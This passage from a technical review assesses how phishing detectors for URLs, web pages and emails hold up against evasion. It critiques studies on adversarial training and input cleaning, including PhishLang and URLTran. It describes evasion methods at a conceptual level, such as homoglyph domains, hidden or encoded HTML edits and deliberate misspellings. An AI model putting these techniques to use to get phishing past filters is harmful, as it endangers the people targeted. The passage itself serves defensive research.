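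Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Microsoft, report a much more favourable result in *URLTran*. Their best detector is a version of BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text, which they trained further to classify URLs. They had six weeks of URLs from people browsing with Edge and Internet Explorer in the summer of 2019, and used four weeks for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing. The test set had 8,742 phishing URLs and about 1.78 million legitimate ones.

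In the raw browsing data, only about one URL in 50,000 was phishing, so even a false positive rate of 0.01% would mean about five false alarms for every phishing URL. Maneriker and colleagues therefore compared detection rates at that false positive rate. On unaltered URLs, their detector caught 86.80% of phishing, against 71.20% for URLNet and 52.15% for Texception, another neural network.

They then altered URLs in three ways. The first replaces one character of a domain name with a homoglyph, a near-identical character from the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. The second puts hyphens between the words of a domain made of several English words. They labeled the results of both "phishing". The third changes the order of a URL's query parameters, the name-and-value pairs at the end. The reordered URL normally still points to the same page, so it keeps its original label, and the detector can learn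 that the order doesn't matter.

The program altered each URL with 50% probability, using one of the three methods at random, and kept both the original and the altered copy in the data. The researchers did this separately for the training, validation and test sets.

The altered URLs greatly reduced the original detector's performance at low false positive rates. After retraining, the detector recovered and did better than the unprotected version. The paper shows this comparison only as curves, without detection rates, so the exact size of the drop and recovery is hard to determine.

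Maneriker and colleagues conclude that the detector can adapt to novel attacks, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because the same three methods produced the altered URLs for both training and testing. Popular websites presumably also appeared in both the training weeks and the test week, so the detector could have learned the correct names of many of the domains that the altered test URLs imitated. The detectors in the brand experiment could not have learned the names of Alibaba or Target this way.

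The makeup of the test set is another reason for caution. If the program altered the test set as the paper describes, it added a copy with a homoglyph for about one legitimate URL in six. The set would then contain nearly 300,000 artificial phishing URLs and 8,742 real ones, so the detection rate would mostly measure whether the detector notices an odd character or an extra hyphen.

Every homoglyph copy in the retraining data has the label "phishing", so the detector could easily learn to flag any domain that mixes alphabets. That would be a sensible rule, but a similar rule for hyphens would be much less sensible because many legitimate domains contain them. If those domains made up a small part of the browsing data, the detector could flag a large share of them and still have a low overall false positive rate.

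### Attacks on lists of URL features

Both studies so far generated one batch of altered URLs and retrained on it. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) instead used Mądry's min-max training, which attacks the current model throughout training. This is a later paper from the group whose constrained attacks appeared in the previous section.

Their URL dataset has 11,430 URLs, half of them phishing, and they used a quarter of it for testing. They represented each URL as a list of 63 features, such as its length, the number of times "www" occurs, and whether its domain appears in DNS records. They wrote down 14 relations that the features of any real URL must satisfy. For example, the host name cannot be longer than the whole URL, and a URL that contains "http" must contain a slash.

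The researchers again used a two-stage attack, with gradient steps first and an evolutionary search on whatever remains. An altered list counts as a success only if it satisfies all 14 relations and stays within a maximum size:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 0.5$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the attacker could move one feature by half its range, or 25 features by a tenth of theirs.

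Simonetto and colleagues tested five kinds of neural network designed for tables of features. The percentages below are detection rates.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 8.9% | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 10.8% | 95.2% | 56.2% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.4% | 69.8% |
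| STG | 93.3% | 58.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 91.8% |

Adversarial training raised the detection rate under attack by 20 to 81 points, and no network detected fewer clean phishing URLs. The attack used during training ignored the 14 relations, so the networks improved even with many unrealisable examples in their training data.

The table has no false positive rates, so TabNet's high figures could mean only that it now flags more URLs, including legitimate ones. Its results on other datasets give some reason to suspect this. On credit data, the retrained TabNet caught none of the loans it should have rejected, down from 67.4%. On hospital data, its detection rate for patients who did not survive rose from 79.7% to 98.4%. Both results could come from a model that now gives nearly every item the same label. The results for TabTransformer and RLN look more trustworthy,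 because their detection rates on clean data stayed roughly stable or rose on all four datasets. After retraining, both networks still missed about 43% of phishing URLs under attack.

A detector's apparent robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. An older gradient attack that also respects the relations reduced the ordinary TabTransformer's detection rate only from 93.6% to 91.9%, while the two-stage attack reduced it to 8.9%. A developer who had used only the older attack would have seen almost no reason to retrain. The retrained networks' detection rates are also upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

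The maximum size of the change matters as much. Without adversarial training, STG caught 81.4% of the attacked URLs when the limit was 0.25, 58.0% at 0.5, 16.1% at 1.0 and none at 5.0. A phisher has no such limit, because choosing a new domain name can change a URL's length and its numbers of digits and hyphens all at once, by any amount.

The test is probably too harsh in another respect. The dataset includes features from outside services, such as page rank, which measures how many other sites link to a page. The 14 relations concern how features fit together, and the researchers describe nothing for the URL data that prevents the attack from changing page rank directly. To change it, a phisher would have to get other sites to link to the page, which takes much longer than choosing a different name.

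## Retraining web-page detectors, and cleaning the page first

Most of a web page's source code never appears on the screen, so a phisher can change much more of a page than of a URL without the victim noticing. For the same reason, a defender can clean the page before the detector classifies it, instead of retraining the detector. The PhishLang paper, which presents a detector that runs in the browser, tests both defences against the same set of attacks.

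### Edits that leave the page looking the same

Those attacks come from *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023), which examined the 22 HTML features of the *SpacePhish* detectors and looked for a way to evade each one. Most of the features are simple checks. One computes the share of links that lead to other sites and compares it with two fixed thresholds. Another looks for hidden sections, but detects only some of the ways a page can hide them. Many of these checks return only −1 for "looks legitimate", 0 for "suspicious" or 1 for "looks like phishing", so a small edit can change the result completely.

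The researchers assembled 16 kinds of edit, 14 of them new, that don't change what the page displays or does. Some add invisible links or other elements to shift the ratios. Others switch a hidden element to a hiding method the feature doesn't check for. Several disguise part of the source code, such as a link or a script, and restore the original when the page loads.

A search program then chooses among the edits by checking how the detector scores the altered pages. It first tries the 11 edits that only work once and keeps each one that lowers the score. Then, in each of five rounds, it tries the five repeatable edits and keeps the best one. This takes 36 queries per page.

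Montaruli and colleagues attacked 100 phishing pages from the DeltaPhish dataset. They tested three algorithms, each with the HTML features alone and with the URL features added, and set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Before the attack, the six detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the pages. About 30 queries were enough to bring all six to zero. The 11 single-use edits alone brought the detection rate below 50% for every detector except the random forest with all 57 features, which still caught 53%. Under the simpler attack from *SpacePhish*, which adds 50 hidden links, that forest caught 96%.

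The attacker in this experiment needs to see the detector's score, which many services don't reveal. The edits also target the features that all six detectors use, so the result shows how fragile this popular feature set is. A detector that analyzes pages differently may do better.

### Fewer edits, more queries

*Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques* (Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, 2026) used the same 16 edits with better search methods. The earlier program always takes the best next step, which can lead to a dead end or add unnecessary edits. Beam search keeps the three best partly edited pages at each step instead of one. Simulated annealing tries random edits and sometimes accepts one that worsens the result. Monte Carlo tree search simulates whole sequences of edits and favours the early edits that led to good results.

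They report that the attacks reduced the average detection rate from 0.80 to 0.05 on the Zenodo dataset and from 0.82 to 0.03 on DeltaPhish. These figures are probably average phishing scores, which the study measures throughout, rather than detection rates. If the average score is 0.05, at most 10% of pages can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.05. For an average of 0.03, the limit is 6%. So even if the figures are average scores, the attacks beat nearly all the detectors on nearly all the pages.

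Beam search needed about three edits per page, compared with about 22 for the earlier program. On one DeltaPhish page, two edits to the links raised a random forest's estimate that the page was legitimate from 0.117 to about 0.82. But beam search needed about 100 queries per page when the detector used all the features. With every method limited to 36 queries against a random forest, the average score after beam search was still about 0.4, and tree search almost never got a page past the detector. Limiting queries to a detector therefore gives some protection, although simulated annealing needed only 8 to 11 queries.

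Pages prepared against one detector also fooled another more than half the time in most pairings. The main exception was that pages prepared against a smaller network fooled a deep neural network only 34% to 49% of the time.

Neither group retrained its detectors on the attacked pages, and both list adversarial training as future work.

### How PhishLang reads a page

*PhishLang*, a 2026 conference paper by Sayak Saha Roy and Shirin Nilizadeh, does test that defence. Their detector uses a parser, a program that breaks the source code into its parts, to pick out the elements that matter for phishing, such as forms, links, buttons, headings, scripts and the page title. It turns them into a short text, and MobileBERT, a compact language model, classifies the page from that text rather than from the 22 features. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh trained the model on 70% of a collection of 22,419 phishing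 pages and about 26,000 legitimate ones. On the remaining 30%, it caught 96% of the phishing pages.

They then ran the search from *Raze to the Ground* on all 6,725 phishing pages in the test set. They left out one edit, which adds a site icon, because their parser ignores icons. The other 15 edits lowered the model's score by varying amounts. For each page, they identified the edit that lowered the score most and called it the primary attack.

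The error rate ranged from 4.1% for a fake copyright notice to 20.9% for encoded scripts. Overall, the model missed 899 attacked pages, or 13.4%. Several of the rates for single edits are higher than this, so each presumably covers only the pages on which that edit did the most damage.

PhishLang's miss rate of 13.4% before any defence is far better than that of the *SpacePhish* detectors, which failed completely under nearly the same search. The thresholds and datasets differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what the detectors read. The edits were built to flip 22 specific checks, which PhishLang does not use. The experiment included no edits designed for PhishLang, and an attacker who designed some could expect to do better.

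### Which attacks the parser removed

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh first changed the parser wherever that was enough to stop an attack, then retrained the model against the remaining attacks. The percentages are the shares of attacked pages that the model classified as legitimate.

| Kind of edit | Before | Defence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden links or similar elements (5 attacks) | 4.4–15.0% | Parser drops hidden elements | 0% |
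| Adding a hidden copyright notice, or hiding sections and frames by another method (3 attacks) | 4.1–8.0% | Parser drops hidden elements | 0% |
| Replacing the dead targets of forms and links (2 attacks) | 4.9–7.9% | Parser checks where they lead | 0% |
| Showing a false page title in the source | 11.3% | Parser ignores scripts when reading the title | 0.6% |
| Disguising links to other sites | 19.0% | Parser checks where they lead | 1.7% |
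| Encoding scripts | 20.9% | Parser decodes them, and retraining | 1.5% |
| Disguising disabled buttons | 17.2% | Retraining | 1.1% |
| Disguising hidden input fields | 13.6% | Retraining | 1.2% |

*PhishLang* reports conflicting results for disguised links and encoded scripts. According to the text, the parser change stopped disguised links completely, and the improvement from 19.0% to 1.7% was for encoded scripts. The table lists that improvement under disguised links. The table is probably right, because its figures for encoded scripts match those given elsewhere in the text. An earlier preprint contains the same contradiction.

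The zeros have a simple explanation. Write $N$ for the cleaning step, $x$ for the original page and $x'$ for the edited one. If cleaning turns both into the same text, $N(x') = N(x)$, then

$$M(F_{N(x')}) = M(F_{N(x)})$$

and the verdict can't change, whatever the model $M$ has learned. Retraining offers no such guarantee. The model still receives the altered text, and it has only become more likely to classify that text correctly.

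The guarantee covers only edits the cleaner recognises. PhishLang's parser looks for three ways of hiding an element and ignores a fourth kind of element altogether, so an element hidden in some other way would still reach the model. Rendering the page as a browser does and reading only what appears would be more thorough but slower. In Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's own comparison, PhishLang took a median of 0.9 seconds per page, while PhishIntention, a detector that captures screenshots, took 9.9 seconds, most of it spent loading and preparing the page.

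Hidden elements did not explain most of the phishing pages that PhishLang missed on the open web. The researchers ran the detector on 42.7 million newly certified domains over three and a half months, then checked which of the sites it had passed were flagged by VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners. Of the 261 missed phishing sites they confirmed, 118 were not in English, 82 had a CAPTCHA in front of the page, 36 put the link in a QR code, and 25 began with a harmless-looking first page. Changing the input can also solve some of these problems. When the developers added a program that translates foreign pages into English before classification, the detector caught 115 of the 118 non-English sites. Translation took a median of half a second and 270 MB of memory.

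### What retraining added

Cleaning could not handle every edit. Legitimate pages also use scripts to disable buttons, for example until the visitor has filled in every field. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh chose not to ignore such scripts because they feared breaking legitimate forms. That fear is justified only if the cleaner alters the page the visitor uses. Cleaning the detector's own copy can't break anything for the visitor, although it may remove information that helps the model recognise an ordinary form.

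They therefore retrained the model on pages whose primary attack was the disguised button, and the share of wrong verdicts fell from 17.2% to 1.1%. The same method worked about as well for hidden input fields.

The model remained weakest on pages that rely on behavioural JavaScript, which reacts to the visitor, for example by redirecting only after a click or by watching for mouse movement. Before any defence, the model missed 73 of 198 such pages under attack. After the parser changes and retraining, it still detected only 85.9% of them, compared with 99.4% of ordinary phishing pages. Many of the misses came from encoded scripts.

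The researchers blamed a shortage of examples, since only 715 phishing pages in their collection belonged to this category. In July 2024, they gathered 17,305 new phishing sites and found 411 more. They ran the attack search on these, added both the originals and the attacked copies to the training data, and retrained again. The detection rate rose to 97.2%. Because they added clean and attacked examples together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training and how much from having more pages of a rare kind.

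### Whether the patched model would survive a new attack

Across the whole test set, the defences cut missed pages from 899 (13.4%) to 91 (1.4%). There are two reasons to expect a worse result in practice.

The researchers may have retested the model only on the old attacked pages. Their overview includes a retest of the patched model, but they never describe running the search again, guided by the new model's scores. This matters a great deal for the attacks handled by retraining, but hardly at all for the ten edits that the parser removes completely. An attacker could easily run a new search, since the developers have released both the detector and the browser extension, and the extension does all its scoring on the user's computer.

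The retraining data may also have overlapped with the test data. For the period before they collected new sites, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh describe running the attack search only on the 6,725 test pages. They then describe retraining on attacked pages, grouped by primary attack, and mention no other source for them. If these were attacked copies of the test pages, the model had already trained on versions of the pages used to measure the improvement. That would help explain why the patched model caught 98.6% of the attacked pages when the original had caught only 96% of the unaltered ones, although the extra phishing data could also have improved the model in general.

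The researchers tested the finished extension, with all its defences, on 500 new, harmless phishing sites they built to imitate 50 well-known brands. It caught 457 of them (91.4%) on the first visit, including 97 of the 100 with behavioural JavaScript. Google's protection in Chrome caught 44.2% in its enhanced mode. The researchers didn't run the attack search on these sites, so the test measures detection of common phishing tricks, not resistance to evasion.

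### What happened to false alarms

The study never reports the false positive rate before and after the defences on one fixed set of legitimate pages. The available figures are encouraging but hard to interpret.

In the live test, the original detector flagged 25,796 sites. The researchers checked 2,500 of these by hand and found that 112 were not phishing. At that rate, the detector would have raised roughly 1,150 false alarms among 42.7 million domains, or about one per 37,000 domains. Many of the false alarms were badly built or unfinished sites with empty links and input fields.

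The patched model corrected 28 of the 112 mistakes and still flagged all 2,388 true phishing sites in the sample. The researchers say this raised the true positive rate to 96.6%, but that figure is the share of flagged sites that were phishing (2,388 of 2,472). It can rise only if the new model drops some of the old false alarms, because the sample contains no sites that the old model had passed.

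New false alarms would have to come from such sites. When the researchers ran the patched model on the full set of domains again, it flagged 1,778 more. They then checked a new sample of flagged sites together with 2,500 randomly chosen legitimate ones. Precision, the share of flagged pages that are really phishing, had risen in all five categories of phishing, including from 94.5% to 96.0% in the regular category. This is reassuring, but precision depends on the mix of phishing and legitimate pages in the sample, and the researchers don't report how many of the 1,778 additional sites were phishing.

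### What each defence costs on legitimate pages

Legitimate pages often hide elements, such as menus that open on a click, error messages and parts of the layout meant for phones. Removing these elements shouldn't confuse a model trained on pages cleaned in the same way, but it does discard a possible sign of phishing, since several of the *SpacePhish* features treat hidden sections and frames as suspicious. If a phishing page keeps its login form hidden until a script reveals it, a cleaner that checks only the initial source code also deletes the strongest evidence of phishing.

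Checking where links lead takes time because the detector has to contact the other site, and a legitimate site may be down or refuse automated visits. Decoding scripts is nearly harmless by comparison, since it only replaces one form of the same code with another.

In retraining, the model learns how much weight to give a suspicious pattern, so it can raise false alarms that careful cleaning would avoid. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh describe adding only attacked phishing pages, so their model may have learned to flag ordinary order forms that use a script to disable a button. Altering some legitimate pages too, as Ismail and colleagues did with emails, would reduce this risk.

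It is therefore better to clean first and retrain on what is left, as the PhishLang developers did. Cleaning should come first for any edit that has no use in a legitimate page, or that the cleaner can undo without losing information. Retraining is more useful when legitimate pages may contain the same code, because the model can take the rest of the page into account.

### Checks beside the classifier

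Researchers have also tried to catch altered pages with a separate program that leaves the classifier unchanged. An early example concerned Google's phishing filter, which ran inside Chrome. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, inferred many of its rules by testing it with data from known sites. The filter had 2,130 rules built from 995 features, such as words on the page and the domains it links to. A rule applied only if the page had every feature in it. The filter added up the weights of the rules that applied and used the sum to compute a logistic score, with a threshold of 0.5.

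An attacker could therefore remove a feature to switch off a rule that counts against the page, or add features to trigger a rule with a negative weight. Lei and colleagues got every phishing page they tried past the filter, taking less than a second per page on average. The attack worked even when their program had access only to the score. Up to 81.25% of the altered pages also fooled Bitdefender TrafficLight, a commercial product whose design is not public.

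Their proposed defence, Pelican, stores the tree of nested elements in the source code of recently detected phishing pages and flags any new page whose tree is similar enough to a stored one. It caught all 915 altered pages in their test, which makes sense because each began as a known phishing page and the edits had to leave most of it intact.

A phisher could avoid the comparison by never publishing the unaltered version, unless other phishers had used the same template before. Pelican may also flag genuine sites, because a fake login page is often a close copy of a real one, so the real page can resemble a stored phishing page as much as any altered copy does. All 915 test pages were phishing pages, so the result gives no false positive rate.

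Lei and colleagues also proposed deleting two groups of weak rules from the filter, apparently those that depend on a single feature and those whose features all occur in a longer rule. Disabling either group did not affect how the filter classified ordinary phishing and legitimate pages. They also advised using more features based on the page's appearance, which a phisher can't change as freely.

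Lo Re and colleagues tested a more general idea, flagging any page whose features look unusual. They tried four standard anomaly detectors on the pages from their own attacks. Two, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, caught only about a quarter of the attacked pages and wrongly flagged 7% to 13% of ordinary ones. The other two caught roughly half to two thirds, with false positive rates of 13% to 27%. With so many false alarms, none of the four is usable as a filter on its own.

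They also tested a classifier trained on how much each feature contributed to the detector's verdict, since attacks can shift those contributions in unusual ways. Assuming half of the test pages were attacked, which fits most of the reported scores, it caught about 40% of the pages from beam search, with a false positive rate of about 5%, and about two thirds of the pages from the *Raze to the Ground* search. Attacks with fewer edits were harder to detect, which is a problem for any defence that relies on attacked pages looking unusual.

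### Detectors that look at the picture

None of the edits described so far affects a detector that uses only a screenshot. Lo Re and colleagues confirmed that the edited pages looked the same as the originals by comparing digital fingerprints of their screenshots. Attackers of a screenshot detector change the picture instead, so cleaning the HTML does not protect it.

Lo Re and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which attackers altered the logos on phishing pages so slightly that the logos still convinced users, and up to 95% of them evaded detectors that identify a brand by its logo. In another, a generative image model drew new versions of a logo that people still recognised but whose pixels were very different.

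Adversarial training works better against slightly altered logos than against redrawn ones. Mądry's method trains on the worst-case change within a small limit per pixel, and a redrawn logo lies far outside any such limit. A developer could add redrawn logos to the training data, but the detector would then have to accept a wider range of pictures as the same brand and might mistake other companies' logos for it.

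Detectors that combine text and images were harder to fool in one test. PhishOracle, a program that adds phishing features to legitimate pages, sharply reduced the detection rates of specialised models but only partly evaded multimodal language models, which analyse a page's text and screenshot together.

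## Retraining phishing-email classifiers

Attackers can change an email's text less freely than the hidden source code of a web page, because the text has to persuade a person. But a reader understands "acc0unt" as easily as "account", while a classifier may treat them as unrelated words. Most studies of retrained email classifiers test this kind of misspelling and report large gains, but the test emails usually come from the same collections as the training emails and contain the same kinds of misspelling.

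### What classifiers lose without a defence

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, tested two classifiers with no protection against evasion. One is a logistic regression that uses TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in an email and how rare it is in the whole collection. The other is DistilBERT, a compact language model. The 82,255 emails used for training and ordinary testing came from six public collections.

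Ahmed and Pourmoafi's tests compared a logistic regression with DistilBERT. On ordinary emails, the two were 98.6% and 99.0% accurate, respectively. Ahmed and Pourmoafi then ran both on 275 emails, published by Gholampour and Verma in 2023, that programs had produced by replacing words or changing characters. Accuracy fell to 64.0% for the logistic regression and 63.6% for DistilBERT, a difference of one email.

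| Classifier | Detection rate, ordinary | Detection rate, altered | False positive rate, ordinary | False positive rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 98.7% | 87.1% | 1.6% | 69.6% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 90.8% | 0.7% | 75.9% |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from false positives rather than evasion. The classifiers wrongly flagged 78 and 85 of the 112 legitimate emails in the set of 275. A phisher gains nothing by altering other people's legitimate emails, so the fall in the detection rate, 12 points for the logistic regression and 8 for DistilBERT, is a better estimate of what an attacker would gain.

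Even that estimate is uncertain. The altered emails came from a collection that neither classifier had trained on, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi give no scores for the same emails before alteration. Some of the loss may come from unfamiliar emails rather than changed words, and the very high false positive rates make this plausible. But the 275 emails already existed, so nobody had tailored them to these two classifiers, and an attacker who could test emails against the classifiers would probably do better.

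### Networks that read characters

Chiper and Ionescu retrained three character-level networks on altered phishing emails. CharCNN detects patterns in short stretches of text. CharGRU and CharBiLSTM process the whole email in order with a running memory, and CharBiLSTM does so in both directions. The test attack, DeepWordBug, could change up to 10% of the characters, half the limit for the training emails. The figures below are accuracy on the test set.

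| Network | Ordinary training, clean emails | Ordinary training, attacked | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharCNN | 93.7% | 91.3% | 95.2% |
| CharGRU | 97.7% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| CharBiLSTM | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.1% |

The attack did little damage in the first place. If it altered only phishing emails, which made up about half of the collection, the detection rate fell by 1 to 5 points, roughly twice the drop in accuracy. A small drop is expected of character-level networks, since one wrong letter leaves the rest of the word intact.

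After retraining, all three networks did better on attacked emails than the originals had on clean ones. The extra training data may have helped. Another possible reason is that Chiper and Ionescu altered only phishing emails, so a network that had learned to flag every typo would do very well on the test.

The published results don't rule out that the retrained networks flag legitimate emails because of misspellings. Chiper and Ionescu say they also tested the networks on clean emails, but they report no scores for that test and no false positive rates. They show one false alarm, a legitimate message containing program code. A simple check would be to misspell some legitimate emails and count how many the retrained networks flag.

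The CharCNN figures also contradict each other. Besides accuracy, Chiper and Ionescu report recall, the share of each class that the network classifies correctly, averaged with each class weighted by its size. If class $c$ has $n_c$ of the $N$ emails and the network gets $k_c$ of them right, this average is

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{k_c}{n_c} = \frac{\sum_c k_c}{N}$$

which is the accuracy. For CharCNN on clean emails, however, the weighted recall is 75.8% and the accuracy is 93.7%, so at least one of them is wrong. For the other two networks, the figures agree to within about half a point.

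The retrained CharGRU was less accurate in a smaller comparison than on the full attacked test set. It classified 94.9% of 1,000 attacked emails correctly, while Llama 3.2, a general language model that classified the same emails from a prompt, got 76.8% right. CharGRU's error rate of 5.1% was more than three times its 1.4% on the full set. If the 1,000 emails were a random sample, chance would explain a difference of about one point at most.

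### Random typos and gradient steps

Sajad trained DistilBERT with random typos, with gradient steps on the embeddings, and with both, using a public collection of 18,650 emails. He then tested the models' accuracy while corrupting a growing share of the characters in each email.

| Training | Clean | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
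| Gradient steps only | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Random typos only | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the random typos. With 20% of characters corrupted, the typos alone raised accuracy by 37 points, and the gradient steps alone raised it by 6. Combining the two added another 1.6 points over the typos alone, or about 45 of the roughly 2,800 test emails. This could be a real improvement, but Sajad used a single random seed for every run, so it's hard to know whether it would recur.

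The result makes sense, because the test corrupted characters in the same way as the training. The model did have to generalise somewhat, since the highest test level was twice as severe as the training level. But Sajad acknowledges that his training doesn't fully cover optimised attacks or paraphrase. In one of his examples, the retrained model failed to flag a phishing email that had no misspellings and calmly asked the reader to review an attached document about a subscription renewal.

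Sajad reports accuracy but no false positive rate, yet his figures show that typos caused false alarms in the ordinary model. About 61% of the emails were legitimate, and the model classified nearly all of these correctly when they were clean. If typos had only made it miss phishing, its accuracy would have been at least about 59%. Accuracy fell to 54.5%, so the model must have flagged at least a tenth of the legitimate emails, even if it missed every phishing email. This fits the high false positive rates on Ahmed and Pourmoafi's altered emails.

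At the highest noise level, the errors of the model trained with both methods could be mostly false alarms or mostly missed phishing. If all were false alarms, the false positive rate would be about 11%.

### Correcting the text before classification

Developers can also correct misspellings before the text reaches the classifier, much as PhishLang's parser removes hidden elements from web pages. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* uses a spelling corrector that can change up to two characters in a word ("settlment" becomes "settlement"), then a program that separates words run together ("travelagency" becomes "travel agency"). The paper compares classifiers trained on this corrected text with classifiers trained after ordinary cleaning, which only lowercases the text and removes things like numbers and punctuation.

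The best detectors in this study used Word2Vec, which gives every word in the training emails a list of 100 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Each detector averages the lists for all the words in an email and classifies the result. It ignores words that were not in the training emails, such as a misspelt "account". An attacker can therefore remove the most suspicious words from the average by misspelling them, while the reader still recognizes them.

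The researchers attacked 498 phishing emails with four programs:

- DeepWordBug, with at most 30 single-character edits per email.
- Pruthi, named after the lead author of the work it imitates, which makes one typing error per word in a limited number of words.
- TextBugger, which may change many words as long as a language model still judges the email's meaning to be similar.
- Their own recipe, which allows at most 16 edits and includes look-alike characters.

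They then cleaned the emails that had evaded a classifier and classified them again. The neural network trained on corrected text caught 88.8% of the emails that had evaded it under DeepWordBug after they were corrected. This figure excludes emails that the network had missed before the attack and emails on which the attack failed. The table below counts all 498 emails and gives detection rates on attacked emails, based on the published counts and the assumption that emails caught under attack are still caught after cleaning.

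| Attack | Neural network, ordinary cleaning | Neural network, spelling correction | Logistic regression, ordinary cleaning | Logistic regression, spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 40% | 78% | 16% | 84% |
| Pruthi | 87% | 83% | 82% | 87% |
| TextBugger | 60% | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Researchers' own | 49% | 79% | 25% | 84% |

Spelling correction helped greatly against DeepWordBug and the researchers' own recipe. It made little difference against TextBugger or against Pruthi, which did little damage anyway. TextBugger altered more than half of the words in a typical email, compared with about a fifth for DeepWordBug, so many errors would remain even if the corrector repaired most of them. The researchers' conclusion that correction substantially improves robustness is therefore too broad. Some of their other figures are unreliable, since the random forest's results for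 Pruthi exactly match those for DeepWordBug, including the average number of queries.

The attack programs searched for edits that fooled the classifier alone, and the spelling corrector ran only afterwards. A real attacker would send emails to the whole system and keep the misspellings that the corrector misses or changes to the wrong word. The detection rates with spelling correction are therefore probably too high.

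Training on corrected text also made the neural network more vulnerable to attack when the corrector was absent. DeepWordBug's success rate against it was 95%, compared with 69% against the network trained after ordinary cleaning. A developer who uses this defence therefore has to make sure that every email is corrected before it reaches the classifier.

The researchers report precision, the share of flagged emails that are phishing, rather than the false positive rate, but the one gives the other. If a detector catches $TP$ phishing emails with precision $P$, it also flags

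$$FP = TP\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

legitimate ones. On 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails from later years than the training data, spelling correction raised the neural network's detection rate from 90.1% to 93.1%. Precision fell from 83.4% to 77.2%, which means that the false positive rate rose from 3.6% to 5.5%. Correction may blur differences that had helped the network recognise ordinary emails, for example by changing surnames or company jargon into common words.

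On these later emails, correction raised the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, for nine of the 15 combinations of classifier and word representation and lowered it for the other six. The researchers nevertheless report a consistent improvement.

### Folding characters, and a check with twelve rewrites

Ismail and colleagues built an email classifier that combines normalisation with retraining. Its cleaning program replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with the ordinary ones, turns digits used as letters back into letters, rejoins words written with spaces between the letters and deletes invisible characters. It also removes links and email addresses, which other parts of the system examine. The same program cleans emails in both training and live use.

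These steps mostly follow fixed rules, unlike spelling correction, which must infer the intended word. An edit that a rule completely reverses can't change the classification, so Ismail and colleagues can respond to a new way of disguising letters by adding a rule, without retraining.

Like Sajad, they trained DistilBERT with gradient steps of length 0.01 and random typos. They also replaced letters with digits in about a sixth of the phishing emails.

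To check the result, they applied their twelve meaning-preserving transformations, $T_1$ to $T_{12}$, to phishing emails that the model already caught. The requirement is

$$M(x) = \text{phishing} \;\Rightarrow\; M(T_i(x)) = \text{phishing} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 12$$

An early version of the model failed, and the final version passed with no evasions. The test is useful to repeat after every change to the model, but a detector that catches very little phishing can also pass, because the test excludes phishing emails that the model misses in their original form. The cleaning program probably also reverses some of the transformations. If so, a pass shows that the cleaning works but reveals little about the adversarial training.

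Ismail and colleagues also wrote eight new phishing emails and six legitimate ones as a final test, and the model classified all 14 correctly. Eight phishing emails is a small sample, and a detector that catches only 70% of such emails would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

In this study, the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged in ordinary test emails rose from 0.8% in the early version to 1.18% in the final one, or 380 more false alarms per 100,000 legitimate emails. The detection rate on the same test set fell from 98.6% to 97.8%.

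### Real phishing that the first version missed

The early version performed slightly better than the final one on that test set, but it detected only 0.8% (about three) of 369 real phishing emails kept out of training. The final version detected 87.3% of them.

Ismail and colleagues credit the improvement to how they rebuilt the training data. They put about 85% of their real phishing emails into training and kept the rest for the test. They limited how many emails any one source could contribute so that no source's vocabulary would dominate. They also paired difficult phishing emails with nearly identical legitimate ones, so the model has to learn what distinguishes them instead of reacting to a phrase they share.

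The typos were part of the same rebuild, and Ismail and colleagues don't report a version with the new data but without adversarial training, so exactly how much each part contributed is unknown. But their explanation is convincing. The 369 emails had not been perturbed, so evasion did not cause the early version's failure on them.

This matters for every robustness claim based on one collection of emails. Suppose a detector catches a share $D$ of some new kind of phishing email before any alteration, and a share $s$ of those stays caught after the attacker perturbs them. Ignoring the few missed emails that a perturbation might expose, its detection rate on the perturbed emails is

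$$D_{\text{perturbed}} \approx D \times s$$

Adversarial training is mainly meant to raise $s$. Researchers usually measure the result on emails from the collection they trained on, where $D$ is close to 1, so the product $Ds$ looks excellent. The early version had a $D$ of 0.008 on real phishing, so it would have caught less than 1% of those emails even if perturbations had never fooled it.

The final version's 87.3% also depends partly on the training and test emails coming from the same archives of real phishing, although Ismail and colleagues kept variants of the same message in the same set. Phishing emails from other sources may be harder to recognise. When the researchers set the decision threshold of their complete system on artificial emails and applied it to real ones, the false positive rate was about 21%.

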